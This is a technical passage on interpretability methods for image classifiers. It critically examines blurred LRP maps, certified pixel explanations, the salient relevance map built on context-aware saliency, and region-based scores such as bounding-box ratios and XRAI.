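Rao and colleagues also compared the blur with SmoothGrad on VGG11 and ResNet18. The blur localised much better in every case except gradient × input on ResNet18. They tried noise levels from 1% to 30% for SmoothGrad and kept the best. However, they used only 15 noisy copies per picture, far fewer than 50, which puts SmoothGrad at some disadvantage.

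### Where the blur fails

In ResNets, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient × input. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation, which VGG19 lacks, was the cause, so they tested a version of VGG19 that includes it. In that version, larger blurring kernels no longer systematically improved gradient × input. The two versions of VGG19 otherwise have the same design, so this is good evidence that batch normalisation is responsible.

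The reason is less certain. Rao and colleagues argue that the normalisation centres its outputs around zero, which effectively randomises the sign of the inputs to the next layer. Because an input's sign helps determine whether its contribution is positive or negative, they argue, the real direction of the evidence ends up in the biases. The first part of this argument seems inconsistent with the usual order of layers, in which a ReLU follows the normalisation and removes negative values before the next convolution. The part about biases is more convincing. Gradient × input leaves out the biases' share of the score, so if that share is large, the total over a neighbourhood no longer reflects what the neighbourhood contributed. Integrated gradients always adds up to the image's score minus the baseline's, with or without biases, which would explain why blurring still helps it.

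Blurring also made the results slightly worse on disconnected grids, where each photograph has its own classifier and cannot influence the scores of the others. Unblurred gradient × input is almost perfect on this test because the gradient outside the correct photograph is zero. Blurring spreads relevance across the border between photographs, and a pixel right at the border passes about half of its relevance to a photograph that had no effect on the score.

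Rao and colleagues did not blur any LRP maps, but some of their results for gradient × input also apply to LRP, because the basic rule reproduces gradient × input when the denominators include the biases. Blurring a basic-rule map should therefore help a great deal on VGG19 and hardly at all in a network with batch normalisation. Blurring should have nearly the same effect on maps from the ε-rule with a small ε.

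If a map produced with the z⁺-rule has no negative values, its relevance cannot cancel, and a blur can change the localisation score only by moving relevance across the borders between photographs. Composites that use the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers already localise well at the pixels. Blurring may make their maps easier to read, but there is no reason to expect the improvement that Rao and colleagues found.

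### Stopping the backward pass early

The backward pass does not have to reach the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, run LRP as usual down to a chosen cut-off layer and then spread the relevance of each neuron evenly over the area below it. If $F_j$ is the receptive field of neuron *j* and $|F_j|$ the number of pixels in it, then

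$$R_p = \sum_{j:\,p\in F_j} \frac{R_j}{|F_j|}$$

They describe this as replacing all the weights below the cut-off with flat ones. Applying the flat rule layer by layer gives a slightly different result, because the receptive fields overlap. Two layers of 3 × 3 filters spread relevance along each axis with weights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, which is close to a small Gaussian blur. Both versions average over positions, and the structure of the network sets the width. This saves a little computation, but the map contains no information about what the lower layers did with the pixels.

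The cut-off must be in the convolutional part of the network, because spreading relevance evenly from a fully connected layer gives a uniform map.

Bach and colleagues compared fine and coarse maps for CaffeNet and for an older type of classifier based on local image descriptors, using photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. The fine maps showed which local cues the classifiers responded to, often hard edges such as those of cutlery for the class "dining table". The coarse maps showed roughly which parts of a scene mattered. For "chair", only the finer map made it easy to see that the older classifier relied mostly on the structure of the chair itself. In a photograph of a dog, that classifier also responded strongly to black pebbles in the snow that looked like eyes. A coarse map could easily hide this mistake by merging the pebbles with the dog. Bach and colleagues compared the maps only by eye,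 so their examples illustrate the trade-off without measuring it.

Rao and colleagues measured localisation at different depths in seven networks, though they enlarged the intermediate maps by interpolation rather than spreading relevance evenly. The localisation of gradient × input and integrated gradients improved steadily from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, while LRP with the z⁺-rule scored highly at every depth. Stopping the propagation early should therefore help the basic rule a lot and z⁺ composites very little.

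The choice between interpolation and even spreading matters because a neuron's receptive field in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 covers most of the picture. Interpolation puts the neuron's relevance directly under its grid position, which gives a neat map but assumes that the cause lies near the centre of the field. Even spreading avoids this assumption but blurs the map by distributing the relevance over the whole field.

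### Certifying single pixels

SmoothGrad makes maps steadier but doesn't guarantee how steady they are. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) also average over noisy pictures in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, but their method gives a guarantee for individual pixels.

They first reduce each map to a yes-or-no question: is this pixel among the top *K*% by relevance? They ask it for 100 noisy copies of the picture and estimate how often each pixel makes the cut. If the probability is reliably above a threshold τ, the pixel gets the label "important". If the probability of missing the cut is reliably above τ, it gets "not important". For all other pixels the method abstains. Each label then holds for every change to the picture whose Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, is below

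$$\rho = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius ρ is 0.10. Because the probabilities come from a sample, the guarantee has a confidence level, here 99.9%.

A radius of 0.10 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a single colour value to change by about 26 grey levels out of 255, or all 150,528 values to change by less than a tenth of a level each. The noisy copies lie about 58 away from the original image. The guarantee therefore protects against tiny changes, but the labels describe pictures hundreds of times further away. It also covers only the labels, so the original LRP map can still change, and a certified pixel need not affect the score.

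The labels also lose much of the map's detail. They don't record amounts of relevance or negative relevance, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class looks the same as one that the network ignores. Anani and colleagues recover some of the ranking by overlaying the results for several values of *K*. On a photograph of a fish, LRP's certified area was the eye at *K* = 5% and the whole fish at *K* = 50%. A stricter threshold would widen the radius, but at τ = 0.95 the method could not certify any pixels from 100 copies, and more copies require more computation.

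Anani and colleagues ran this test on 12 methods, using 100 ImageNet pictures per network. Among maps computed at the pixels, LRP had the second-highest share of certified pixels. RISE, which hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and records the effect on the score, had the highest. The share was close to zero for gradient × input and integrated gradients. Deleting the pixels certified as most important in the LRP and RISE maps lowered the network's confidence fastest.

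The LRP maps came from a composite that used the z⁺-rule in most of the convolutional layers. The basic rule would give the same near-zero result as gradient × input, so the better result is due to the composite, not to LRP in general. A high certified share also doesn't guarantee that a map localises well. At the last layer of ResNet-18, plain gradients produced an almost constant grid pattern that was very easy to certify but localised no better than chance.

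### Smoothing inside the network

All of these methods take the trained network as given. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, change the network instead. They insert a block that blurs each feature map *A* with a Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

$$A' = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big)$$

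The block sits after the first convolutional or residual block, where it worked best. It was combined with adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered slightly to make it fail.

The resulting gradient map needs no smoothing afterwards, so it describes the network that is in use. But this is a new network, so the map doesn't explain why an existing classifier made a decision. The new network is also less accurate on ordinary pictures. The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing. Output stability compares the change in a gradient map to the change in the logits, and lower values are better.

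| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Output stability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output stability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Most of the loss of accuracy comes from the adversarial training. This training also makes the networks much more resistant to deliberate attacks, and their maps concentrate on fewer pixels and change less when someone adds noise to the picture. Smoothing made the maps even less sensitive to noise. Bhusal and colleagues present it as a remedy for the output stability lost through adversarial training, and it does restore part of that stability, though very little on CIFAR-10. With the Gaussian filter, the gradient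 maps still had lower output stability than those of the ordinary network on all three datasets. A median filter did better, raising output stability above that of ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette.

The tests covered plain gradients and integrated gradients, not LRP. The gradient results have some bearing on the basic rule, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, but little on composites, whose maps are already fairly stable.

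Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. The averages for whether the students trusted the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. They trusted the ordinarily trained network least because its maps looked the noisiest, even though it was the most accurate on ordinary pictures, by about ten percentage points on both datasets.

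## The salient relevance map, which turns relevant pixels into attention areas

Blurring spreads every pixel's relevance over its neighbours. The salient relevance (SR) map instead keeps the parts of a relevance map that look different from the rest. Li, Tian and colleagues proposed it in *Beyond saliency* (2017, revised 2019) because they thought LRP maps showed isolated pixels where a person would look for areas.

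The saliency detector run on the relevance map is older than the salient relevance (SR) method and does not involve neural networks. Most of the SR map's strengths and weaknesses follow from how the detector works.

### Context-aware saliency

In *Context-Aware Saliency Detection* (2010), Goferman, Zelnik-Manor and Tal wanted to detect the parts of a picture that people would mention when describing it. Earlier detectors were designed to find the points where a viewer looks first, or a single dominant object. People gave a photograph of a weightlifter titles such as "Olympic victory", so the new detector was meant to mark the weights and the Olympic logo as well as the athlete. Goferman and colleagues used it to shrink photographs without distorting the important parts, and to cut out pieces of holiday pictures for a collage.

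The algorithm scales the picture to 250 pixels on its longer side and covers it with patches of 7 × 7 pixels that overlap by half. A square picture yields nearly 5,000 patches. Each patch is a list of 147 numbers, three colour values for each of its 49 pixels. The colour distance between two patches is the Euclidean distance between their lists, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The position distance is how far apart the patches lie, divided by the longer side of the picture. The two combine into one measure of dissimilarity:

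$$d(p_i, p_j) = \frac{d_{\text{colour}}(p_i, p_j)}{1 + 3\,d_{\text{position}}(p_i, p_j)}$$

For each patch $p_i$, the algorithm finds the 64 patches $q_k$ with the smallest dissimilarity and turns their average into a saliency value:

$$S_i = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1}{64}\sum_{k=1}^{64} d(p_i, q_k)\right)$$

If even the 64 closest matches look different, the patch is unusual and *S* is high.

Suppose a patch's colour distance to each of its 64 matches is 0.6. If the matches are close by, at a position distance of 0.05, the dissimilarity is 0.6/1.15 ≈ 0.52 and *S* is about 0.41. If they are half a picture away, at 0.5, the dissimilarity is 0.6/2.5 = 0.24 and *S* is about 0.21. Distant matches therefore lower a patch's saliency more than nearby ones. Goferman and colleagues wanted this because a background such as sky tends to have similar patches all over the picture, while an object's patches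 tend to be close together.

The algorithm repeats the calculation with the picture at 100%, 80%, 50% and 30% of its size and averages the results. At each size, it also searches for matches in copies of the picture at half and a quarter of that size, though never below 20% of the original. A patch 7 pixels wide in the 30% copy covers a width of about 23 pixels in the full-sized picture. In a photograph of a bird on a wire, the finest scale picked up every detail, including those in the background, while the coarsest picked up mostly the bird.

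The next step adds context. Pixels whose average saliency $\bar S_i$ exceeds 0.8 become foci of attention, and every other pixel loses saliency in proportion to its distance from the nearest focus, which is again scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\hat S_i = \bar S_i\,\big(1 - d_{\text{foci}}(i)\big)$$

A pixel with a saliency of 0.5 keeps 0.45 at a distance of 0.1 from a focus, but only 0.2 at a distance of 0.6. Because this step multiplies saliency by a factor that is never greater than 1, it can't raise any pixel's value, and a pixel that starts at zero stays at zero. Goferman and colleagues describe the step as increasing the saliency of interesting background near an object, but the increase is only relative to the background further away. Finally, the algorithm runs a face detector and gives the pixels of any face the maximum value.

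### A threshold out of reach

As written, the formulas never produce a focus. The dissimilarity *d* is at most 1, so *S* is at most 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63, and averaging over four scales can't raise it to 0.8.

The real ceiling on *S* is lower still, because the algorithm picks the 64 patches with the smallest *d*. Since *d* shrinks with distance, faraway patches can be picked even if they look completely different. For a patch in the middle of a square picture, at least 64 others near the corners are more than 0.6 away in position. Even with a colour distance of 1, their dissimilarity is below 0.36, which limits *S* to about 0.3. The middle of a real picture would therefore not reach the 0.41 in the example above, which only illustrates how the formula behaves.

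A working version must therefore rescale the saliency map before applying the threshold, most likely by dividing it by its highest value. Goferman and colleagues do not mention this step in the 2010 paper. They also do not mention it on the web page for their code, where they describe the code as based on their papers "with some small modifications". Li and colleagues copy the threshold of 0.8 into their own pseudocode, also without rescaling.

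If the map is divided by its own maximum, every picture with any variation has at least one focus, however little stands out in it. Always finding a focus is convenient for making collages, but it is less suitable for relevance maps, because the network may not have relied on any particular area.

### How well the detector works on photographs

Goferman and colleagues tested the detector on 62 photographs in which people had marked the regions containing objects, and it outperformed two earlier methods. In *What Makes a Patch Distinct?* (2013), Margolin and two of the original three researchers, Tal and Zelnik-Manor, point out a weakness. On photographs of a flower and a cat, the context-aware detector marks the outlines but misses the interiors, because a patch inside a uniform area has many close matches while a patch on the edge has few.

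They also object to the use of nearest matches. A patch can have the same 64 closest matches in two pictures, and so the same saliency, even if it fits in with the rest of one picture and is out of place in the other. They compared five algorithms, their own new one and the four best from an earlier benchmark, on five sets of photographs. The context-aware detector came fourth overall, which places it among the better detectors of its time but well short of a standard for what people see.

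### From relevance map to SR map

Li and colleagues first run LRP on the class with the highest probability. They start from that probability rather than the logit, a choice that normally changes only the scale of the relevance map. The detector then scales the colour distances, so the strength of the prediction doesn't affect the result. A network that is 30% sure of its answer can produce an SR map as bright as that of a network that is 99% sure.

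The second step runs context-aware saliency on the relevance map, with the same formulas. Li and colleagues write that the detector follows all four of its psychological principles, the last of which covers high-level factors such as faces. However, their pseudocode stops before the face detector. Leaving it out is better, because it would mark faces regardless of the network. For display, they lay the SR map over the edges of the original photograph. These edges make the picture easier to read but contain no information about the network.

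Li and colleagues do not state which propagation rule produced their relevance maps. Their background section gives the formula with ε. A footnote on the implementation refers to a tutorial by Grégoire Montavon, one of the developers of LRP, but this does not identify the rule, because the VGG-16 code in the later text of Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), dated September 2019, combines four rules. It applies the basic rule in the fully connected layers, the ε-rule in the upper convolutional layers, the γ-rule with γ = 0.25 in the lower ones and the z^B-rule at the pixels.

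The choice of rule greatly affects the detector's input. After a composite, the detector would have much less to clean up than after the ε-rule with a small ε. Without knowing which rule was used, we can't tell how much of a tidy SR map is due to the second step.

Li and colleagues also don't say how they converted relevance into an image for the detector. Relevance is one number per pixel and may be negative, while the detector expects three colour values. Khosravan, Celik and colleagues (2016) had a similar problem with grey lung scans in *Gaze2Segment*, and replaced the colour distance with the difference in intensity. The same substitution would work for relevance, but so would several others, and the substitutions differ considerably in how they treat negative relevance.

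*Gaze2Segment* uses the detector more cautiously. Khosravan and colleagues doubted that saliency alone could find lesions, which often do not stand out on a scan. They recorded where radiologists looked, used the time spent on each area to decide which region to examine, and used the detector only to pick a starting point within that region. The SR map uses the detector without a second source such as gaze data.

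### What an SR value means

An SR value measures how unusual the relevance is around a pixel, so unlike relevance values, SR values do not add up to the score or to any other meaningful total.

An SR map made from shades of grey, with black for the lowest relevance and white for the highest, cannot show how much of the score came from an area, or even whether one area contributed more than another. Adding 1 to the relevance of every pixel in a 224 × 224 picture raises the total relevance by 50,176 but leaves the shades of grey, and so the SR map, unchanged. Doubling every value does not change the map either.

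Li and colleagues call the highlighted regions attention areas and describe them as the places from which the network learns features of the object. A blue rectangle marks these areas in their overview figure. The algorithm itself returns a graded map with no boundaries, so the extent of an attention area depends on the viewer or on a threshold added afterwards.

Li and colleagues also compare the networks to human vision, in which the eyes move selectively from place to place, although AlexNet and VGG-16 never select an area to look at. They presumably mean that some areas affect the score more than others, which is possible. But anyone who concludes from an SR map that the network relied on an area is assuming that the relevance map is faithful and that unusual relevance coincides with a large effect on the score. The detector provides no evidence for either assumption.

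An area can also include pixels that had no relevance. If a network recognises a dog by its eyes and nose, the patches between them contain parts of these features, particularly at the coarser scales, so the SR map may show one connected face, which is how people would describe the picture. The only way to tell whether the cheeks affected the score is to change them and see whether the score changes.

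### The piano and the horse

The first example in *Beyond saliency* is a photograph that AlexNet correctly classified as "grand piano". The LRP map marked the piano but also many pixels elsewhere, especially near the top of the picture. The SR map showed mainly the piano in the foreground. Li and colleagues count this as a success, arguing that the relevant pixels should lie on the piano if the network recognises a piano.

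That argument assumes what the map is supposed to show. Zeiler and Fergus had already found a feature map that responded to the grass behind the objects, so relevance outside an object can be correct. The pixels near the top may have been noise, or AlexNet may have been using the room, in which case the SR map removed correct relevance. Otsuki and colleagues make a similar assumption when they call their maps of a water ouzel, a camel and a ram more appropriate than Grad-CAM's because theirs cover less of the background.

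The second photograph shows a horse, a man and a horse trailer. The detector marked all three when run on the photograph itself. AlexNet classified the picture as "sorrel", a reddish horse, and the SR map showed the horse and the man's hair. Li and colleagues suggest that the map included the hair because its colour and texture resemble the horse's coat.

This is better evidence, because the map differs from what a person would notice and the difference fits the predicted class. It shows that the SR map keeps some information about the network. However, all of that information was already in the relevance map. Li and colleagues left that map out of the figure to save space, so readers cannot check whether the horse stood out just as clearly before the detector ran.

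Li and colleagues also compared the SR map with Deep SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT and divides the output among the pixels the way Shapley values divide a joint profit among partners. Like LRP, Deep SHAP scores individual pixels, so this comparison is again between a map of pixels and a map of regions. A preference for regions would favour the SR map regardless of which method describes the network better.

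### Explaining mistakes

Li and colleagues next used SR maps to explain why networks misclassify images. They compared AlexNet with VGG-16 on a photograph of a bus and concluded that AlexNet, the less accurate of the two, fails to tell several objects apart. For VGG-16, they chose a photograph of a grey wolf running away from an ox. The detector marked the wolf, which is in the centre, but VGG-16 classified the image as "ox", and the SR map showed only the ox at the left. They concluded that VGG-16 can recognise only a single object and ignores the context. They give eight more cases, including one where the network picked out a mailbox and another where it picked out a desk.

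The conclusion does not follow, because the SR map explained only the score for "ox". VGG-16 may well have detected the wolf and given it a slightly lower score. In Montavon's tutorial, VGG-16 gave a photograph of a castle a logit of 11.0 for "castle", but also 7.1 each for "street sign" and "traffic light", which Montavon says are also in the picture. To find out whether VGG-16 detected the wolf, one would have to compute a second map for "grey wolf" and compare the two logits.

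The interpretation also changes with the outcome. When an SR map shows one object and leaves out the rest, this counts as real understanding for the horse, where the answer was right, but for the wolf, where the answer was wrong, it counts as a failure to grasp the context. The maps look alike in this respect, so they cannot distinguish understanding from failure.

The most informative experiment compares VGG-16 with VGG-Face, a network with the same 16-layer design but trained on 2.6 million pictures of faces. On a photograph of a girl holding a puppy, the SR map for VGG-Face marked the girl's face, while the map for VGG-16 marked the puppy's face, and VGG-16 classified the image as "Labrador retriever". The maps differed in the same way on eight more photographs, including one where the map for VGG-Face marked a face and the map for VGG-16 marked a harp.

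The photograph, the detector and the architecture are the same here, so the difference must come from the weights and the classes they were trained on. The SR map therefore cannot be showing only what is eye-catching in the photograph. Li and colleagues say the contrast arises because VGG-16 never saw human faces in training. This is too strong, since ImageNet includes pictures with people in them, such as the man with the horse. But ImageNet has no class for faces, which is enough to explain the result.

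The experiment still does not test the second step, because the two networks' relevance maps would presumably differ in the same way, and blurring them might show the face and the dog just as clearly.

### A score for looking like the photograph

Li and colleagues ran a quantitative test with AlexNet on 500 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They ran the detector on each photograph and treated the resulting reference map as the true perception of a human observer. They then measured how closely the LRP map and the SR map resembled it.

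The measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures *x* and *y* window by window:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, and the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Two identical pictures score 1.

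The similarity scores varied so much between photographs that Li and colleagues reported a ratio, the SR map's score divided by the LRP map's, which averaged 1.70. For a picture of a parachute, the LRP map scored 0.276 and the SR map 0.504. For a picture of a rabbit, the scores were 0.049 and 0.083. The rabbit's ratio is close to the average, but neither of its maps looked much like the reference.

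An average of ratios can be misleading because photographs with very low scores strongly affect it. Suppose the similarity falls from 0.50 to 0.45 in four photographs and rises from 0.01 to 0.05 in a fifth. The ratios are 0.9 for the first four and 5 for the fifth, so they average 1.72, although the SR map did worse on four of the five.

A more serious problem is that the SR map and the reference come from the same detector, which produces smooth areas around a few foci. Some of their similarity therefore comes from the detector, which is not applied to the LRP map.

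SSIM also penalises scatter itself. If the reference has a variance of 1 within a window, and a second map consists of the reference plus unrelated noise with a variance of 24, their covariance is 1 and the noisy map's variance is 25. The second factor of the formula, ignoring the constant, is then 2/(1 + 25) ≈ 0.08. If smoothing reduced the noise variance to 1 and left the rest intact, the factor would be 2/(1 + 2) ≈ 0.67. Almost any smoothing could therefore raise the score without adding information about the network.

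Li and colleagues did not run simple controls that could have separated these effects. One would be to apply a Gaussian blur to the LRP map and compute its similarity to the reference. Another would be to shuffle the blocks of the relevance map, or compute the map from a network with random weights, before running the detector. If these maps also scored well above the raw LRP map, the ratio of 1.70 would mostly reflect the detector.

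Even with such controls, the score would measure agreement with a model of human saliency rather than how well the map shows what the network uses. If a network relies on the ox, a perfect map of it should not resemble the reference, which shows the wolf. Similarly, the SR map for the horse scores lower because it leaves out the man and the trailer. Li and colleagues notice the tension, and attribute low scores to photographs with complex backgrounds, where the reference includes things that the network does not use. But this means that the score is lowest for the pictures on which the network and people differ, which is where a map of the network would be most useful.

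Li and colleagues did not remove any region, so their experiments do not show whether the attention areas affect the network's score more than the parts the detector discarded. A direct test would be to cover an attention area and compare the drop in the score with the drop from covering an area of the same size elsewhere. Pixel flipping applies this idea to single pixels.

### The SR map as a visual aid

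The best defence of the SR map is that it was meant to be viewed by people. Li and colleagues describe it in their abstract as a "convenient visual interface", and an interface does not have to conserve relevance or reproduce every number. Someone looking through hundreds of maps of scattered pixels may be glad of one that points to a few places worth checking.

This defence supports using SR maps to find hypotheses. For example, nobody would have thought to ask about the man's hair without the map, and the suggestion is easy to check by recolouring the hair and recording the logit for "sorrel". The defence does not support the paper's stronger claims, such as that the map reveals the network's true perception. Li and colleagues also did not test whether viewers understand a network better with the SR map. The survey by Bhusal and colleagues suggests that a tidy map can also raise people's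 confidence for the wrong reason.

The method is also slow for an interface. An SR map takes 40 to 200 seconds per image, far longer than LRP alone or LRP with a blur, probably because of the search for similar patches. Margolin and colleagues measured about 40 seconds for an exact search on photographs of at most 150 pixels. Their different way of finding unusual patches took about 0.3 seconds and was also more accurate on photographs.

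A visual aid should at least point to the right places, but the algorithm's formulas imply that this one would not in some cases. The cases below are deductions rather than experimental results, and they assume that the implementation follows the published description and divides the saliency map by its maximum.

The SR map can leave out evidence that is spread evenly over a texture such as fur or grass. Suppose a network recognises sheep by the pasture, and 90% of the relevance lies evenly on a lawn while 10% lies on a ball. A square of lawn about 31 pixels wide contains 64 overlapping patches at full size, and a square about 105 pixels wide contains 64 at the coarsest scale. If the lawn is larger than that, each patch well inside it has 64 identical matches at every scale, so its saliency is zero and the context step cannot raise it. The SR map then shows the ball and the rim of the lawn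 but leaves out most of the evidence.

Real relevance on grass or fur varies from pixel to pixel, so the interior would be dim rather than black. Margolin and colleagues found the same failure in photographs of the flower and the cat. It matters for any class that a network recognises by texture, and a simple blur would avoid it.

A second similar object can lower the saliency of the first. In this example, a dog's patches differ from one another by a colour distance of 0.2, lie about 0.05 apart, and look very different from the background. If there is only one dog, its patches have a dissimilarity of 0.2/1.15 ≈ 0.17 and a saliency of about 0.16. If an equally relevant second dog stands half a picture away, the closest matches for the first dog's patches are on the second dog, so their dissimilarity falls to 0.2/2.5 = 0.08 and their saliency halves to about 0.08.

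Dividing by the maximum makes up for this if the dogs are the only relevant things in the picture. But if the picture also contains a single ball with an intermediate saliency, the ball now outranks both dogs, although neither its relevance nor the first dog's has changed.

**Negative relevance.** SR values cannot be negative, so the map never shows whether an area counted for or against the class. Whether evidence against the class appears at all depends on the conversion that Li and colleagues left unstated. The table gives the colour distance between single pixels with relevances of +1, 0 and −1, where 1 is the largest distance in the picture:

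| Conversion | +1 and 0 | −1 and 0 | +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, from lowest to highest value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Grey, absolute value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey, negative values set to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Heatmap in red, white and blue | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1 |

With the first two conversions, an area of negative relevance stands out from a neutral background as much as a positive one, and a viewer would take it for part of what the network recognised. The third conversion hides areas of negative relevance. With the heatmap, evidence against the class would look more salient than equally strong evidence for it, because pure blue is further from white than pure red is in the colour space that the detector uses.

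Networks sometimes rely on a photographer's small watermark in a corner instead of the object, and a user would particularly want to know about this. If the watermark holds nearly all the relevance, the SR map should show it well, since it is compact and unlike everything else.

A watermark in the corner does worse when there is a competing spot in the middle of the picture. The formula gives a corner patch that looks completely unlike the others a saliency of about 0.18, compared with 0.29 for an equally unusual patch in the centre, because the matches for a corner patch can lie much further away. After division by the maximum, the centre has a value of 1 and the corner about 0.65, which is below the 0.8 needed to become a focus. The context step then lowers the watermark's value to about 0.26, because it lies at a distance of 0.6 from the centre. The two spots had the same relevance, but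 the watermark is only about a quarter as strong in the SR map.

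## Other ways of scoring regions instead of pixels

SR values do not add up to the network's score, so an SR map does not show how much of the score an area accounts for. Several other methods also present regions, and some of them do show each region's share of the score. These methods differ mainly in where they get the regions. A person may draw them beforehand, software may extract them from the photograph, or they may come from the network's own feature maps.

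An imagined photograph makes the methods easier to compare. It shows a horse in a meadow, with a photographer's tag in small print in one corner. A network gives it a logit of 10 for "horse", which LRP divides as follows:

| Part of the picture | Pixels | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 10,000 | 5 |
| Tag | 500 | 3 |
| Meadow | 20,000 | 1 |
| Sky | 19,500 | 1 |
| Total | 50,000 | 10 |

### Boxes around the object

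The relevance of a region is the sum of the relevance of its pixels. If the horse exactly fills the box drawn around it, the box has a relevance of 5, which is half the logit. As long as the propagation rules conserve relevance, a region's relevance is its share of the output.

*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) uses such sums to track a vision transformer, a network with attention layers, as it trains on bird pictures. It takes two regions, the recognisable features of the bird and the background, and divides the relevance of each by the logit. The two fractions add up to about 1.

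Other measures, including one in *Extremal Contours* (2025), count only the positive relevance inside the object, as the localisation score does. Their results differ from the object's share of the logit when some relevance is negative. If the sky had −1 instead of +1, the logit would be 8, and the horse would have 63% of it but 56% of the positive relevance.

In 2016, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used boxes to measure how much two classifiers relied on context, meaning the scene around the object. (They also documented a real horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag.) One classifier was a deep network based on CaffeNet. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local patterns of a whole picture in one long list of statistics. Their measure compares the average relevance of a pixel outside the box with that of a pixel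 inside:

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{out}}} R_p}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

The table shows the ratio for some of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Class | Fisher vectors | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
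| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Average of all 20 classes | 0.43 | 0.30 |

For boats, the Fisher vector classifier gave pixels outside the bounding box slightly more relevance on average than pixels inside it, and its maps marked the water under the boat. Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the classifier to do badly on boats out of the water, but they did not test this. They concluded that deep networks look at the object and ignore its context. That conclusion is too strong, because the deep network had a higher ratio of outside to inside relevance than the Fisher vector classifier in eight of the 20 classes, including chairs and sofas.

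The ratio is also easy to misread because it compares average relevance per pixel, not shares of the output. In the imagined photograph, half the logit comes from outside the box, but the ratio is (5/40,000)/(5/10,000) = 0.25 because the background has four times as many pixels. A reader could wrongly conclude from the 0.25 that the classifier concentrates on the horse.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of depth either, because the deep network was pretrained on ImageNet, while the Fisher vector classifier was trained only on PASCAL VOC images. The Fisher vector maps also spread relevance evenly over each local patch, so some of an object's relevance falls outside its bounding box.

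A box also cannot show which features inside it a classifier used. Both classifiers had low ratios for sheep, but the Fisher vector maps marked the wool's texture, while the deep network's maps marked the animal's outline.

### Superpixels and XRAI

Nobody would draw a box around the tag without already suspecting it. Superpixels avoid this problem. They are patches of similar colour that software cuts out of the photograph, and a method can rank them by the relevance they contain. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, proposed the best-known version, which works as follows:

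1. Cut the picture into segments six times, with settings from fine to coarse. Drop segments of fewer than 20 pixels and widen the others by 5 pixels, so that they include their own edges.
2. Compute integrated gradients once from a black baseline and once from a white one. A black baseline alone gives black pixels nothing, even on a black beetle.
3. Start with an empty mask *M*. For each segment *s*, compute the average attribution of the pixels that the mask does not yet cover:

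$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s\setminus M|}\sum_{i\in s\setminus M} A_i$$

4. Add the segment with the highest average to the mask, and repeat step 3 until the mask covers the picture or no segments are left.

Kapishnikov and colleagues justify the ranking by noting that integrated gradients add up, so a region with a larger sum should matter more. However, the algorithm ranks by the average, which can select a different region. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) points out that any attribution method can replace integrated gradients in XRAI, so the relevance values of the imagined photograph will do as an example:

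| Segment | Pixels | Sum | Average per 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 500 | 3 | 6 |
| Horse | 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Horse and meadow together | 30,000 | 6 | 0.2 |

Ranking by sum selects the horse and meadow together, because a larger segment scores higher whenever the extra area has any positive relevance. Ranking by average selects the tag, then the horse, and widening the segments does not change this order. If the tag measures 50 × 10 pixels, it grows to 60 × 20, and its average falls to about 2.5, still five times the horse's.

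XRAI ranks segments by the order in which they joined the mask, but it doesn't give each region's share of the output. These shares are easy to recover by summing the attributions of the pixels added at each step, since those pixels do not overlap with earlier ones. The sums can be printed next to the regions. With LRP, they are shares of the logit. With integrated gradients as Kapishnikov and colleagues use them, they are shares of the difference between the picture's softmax probability and the baseline's.

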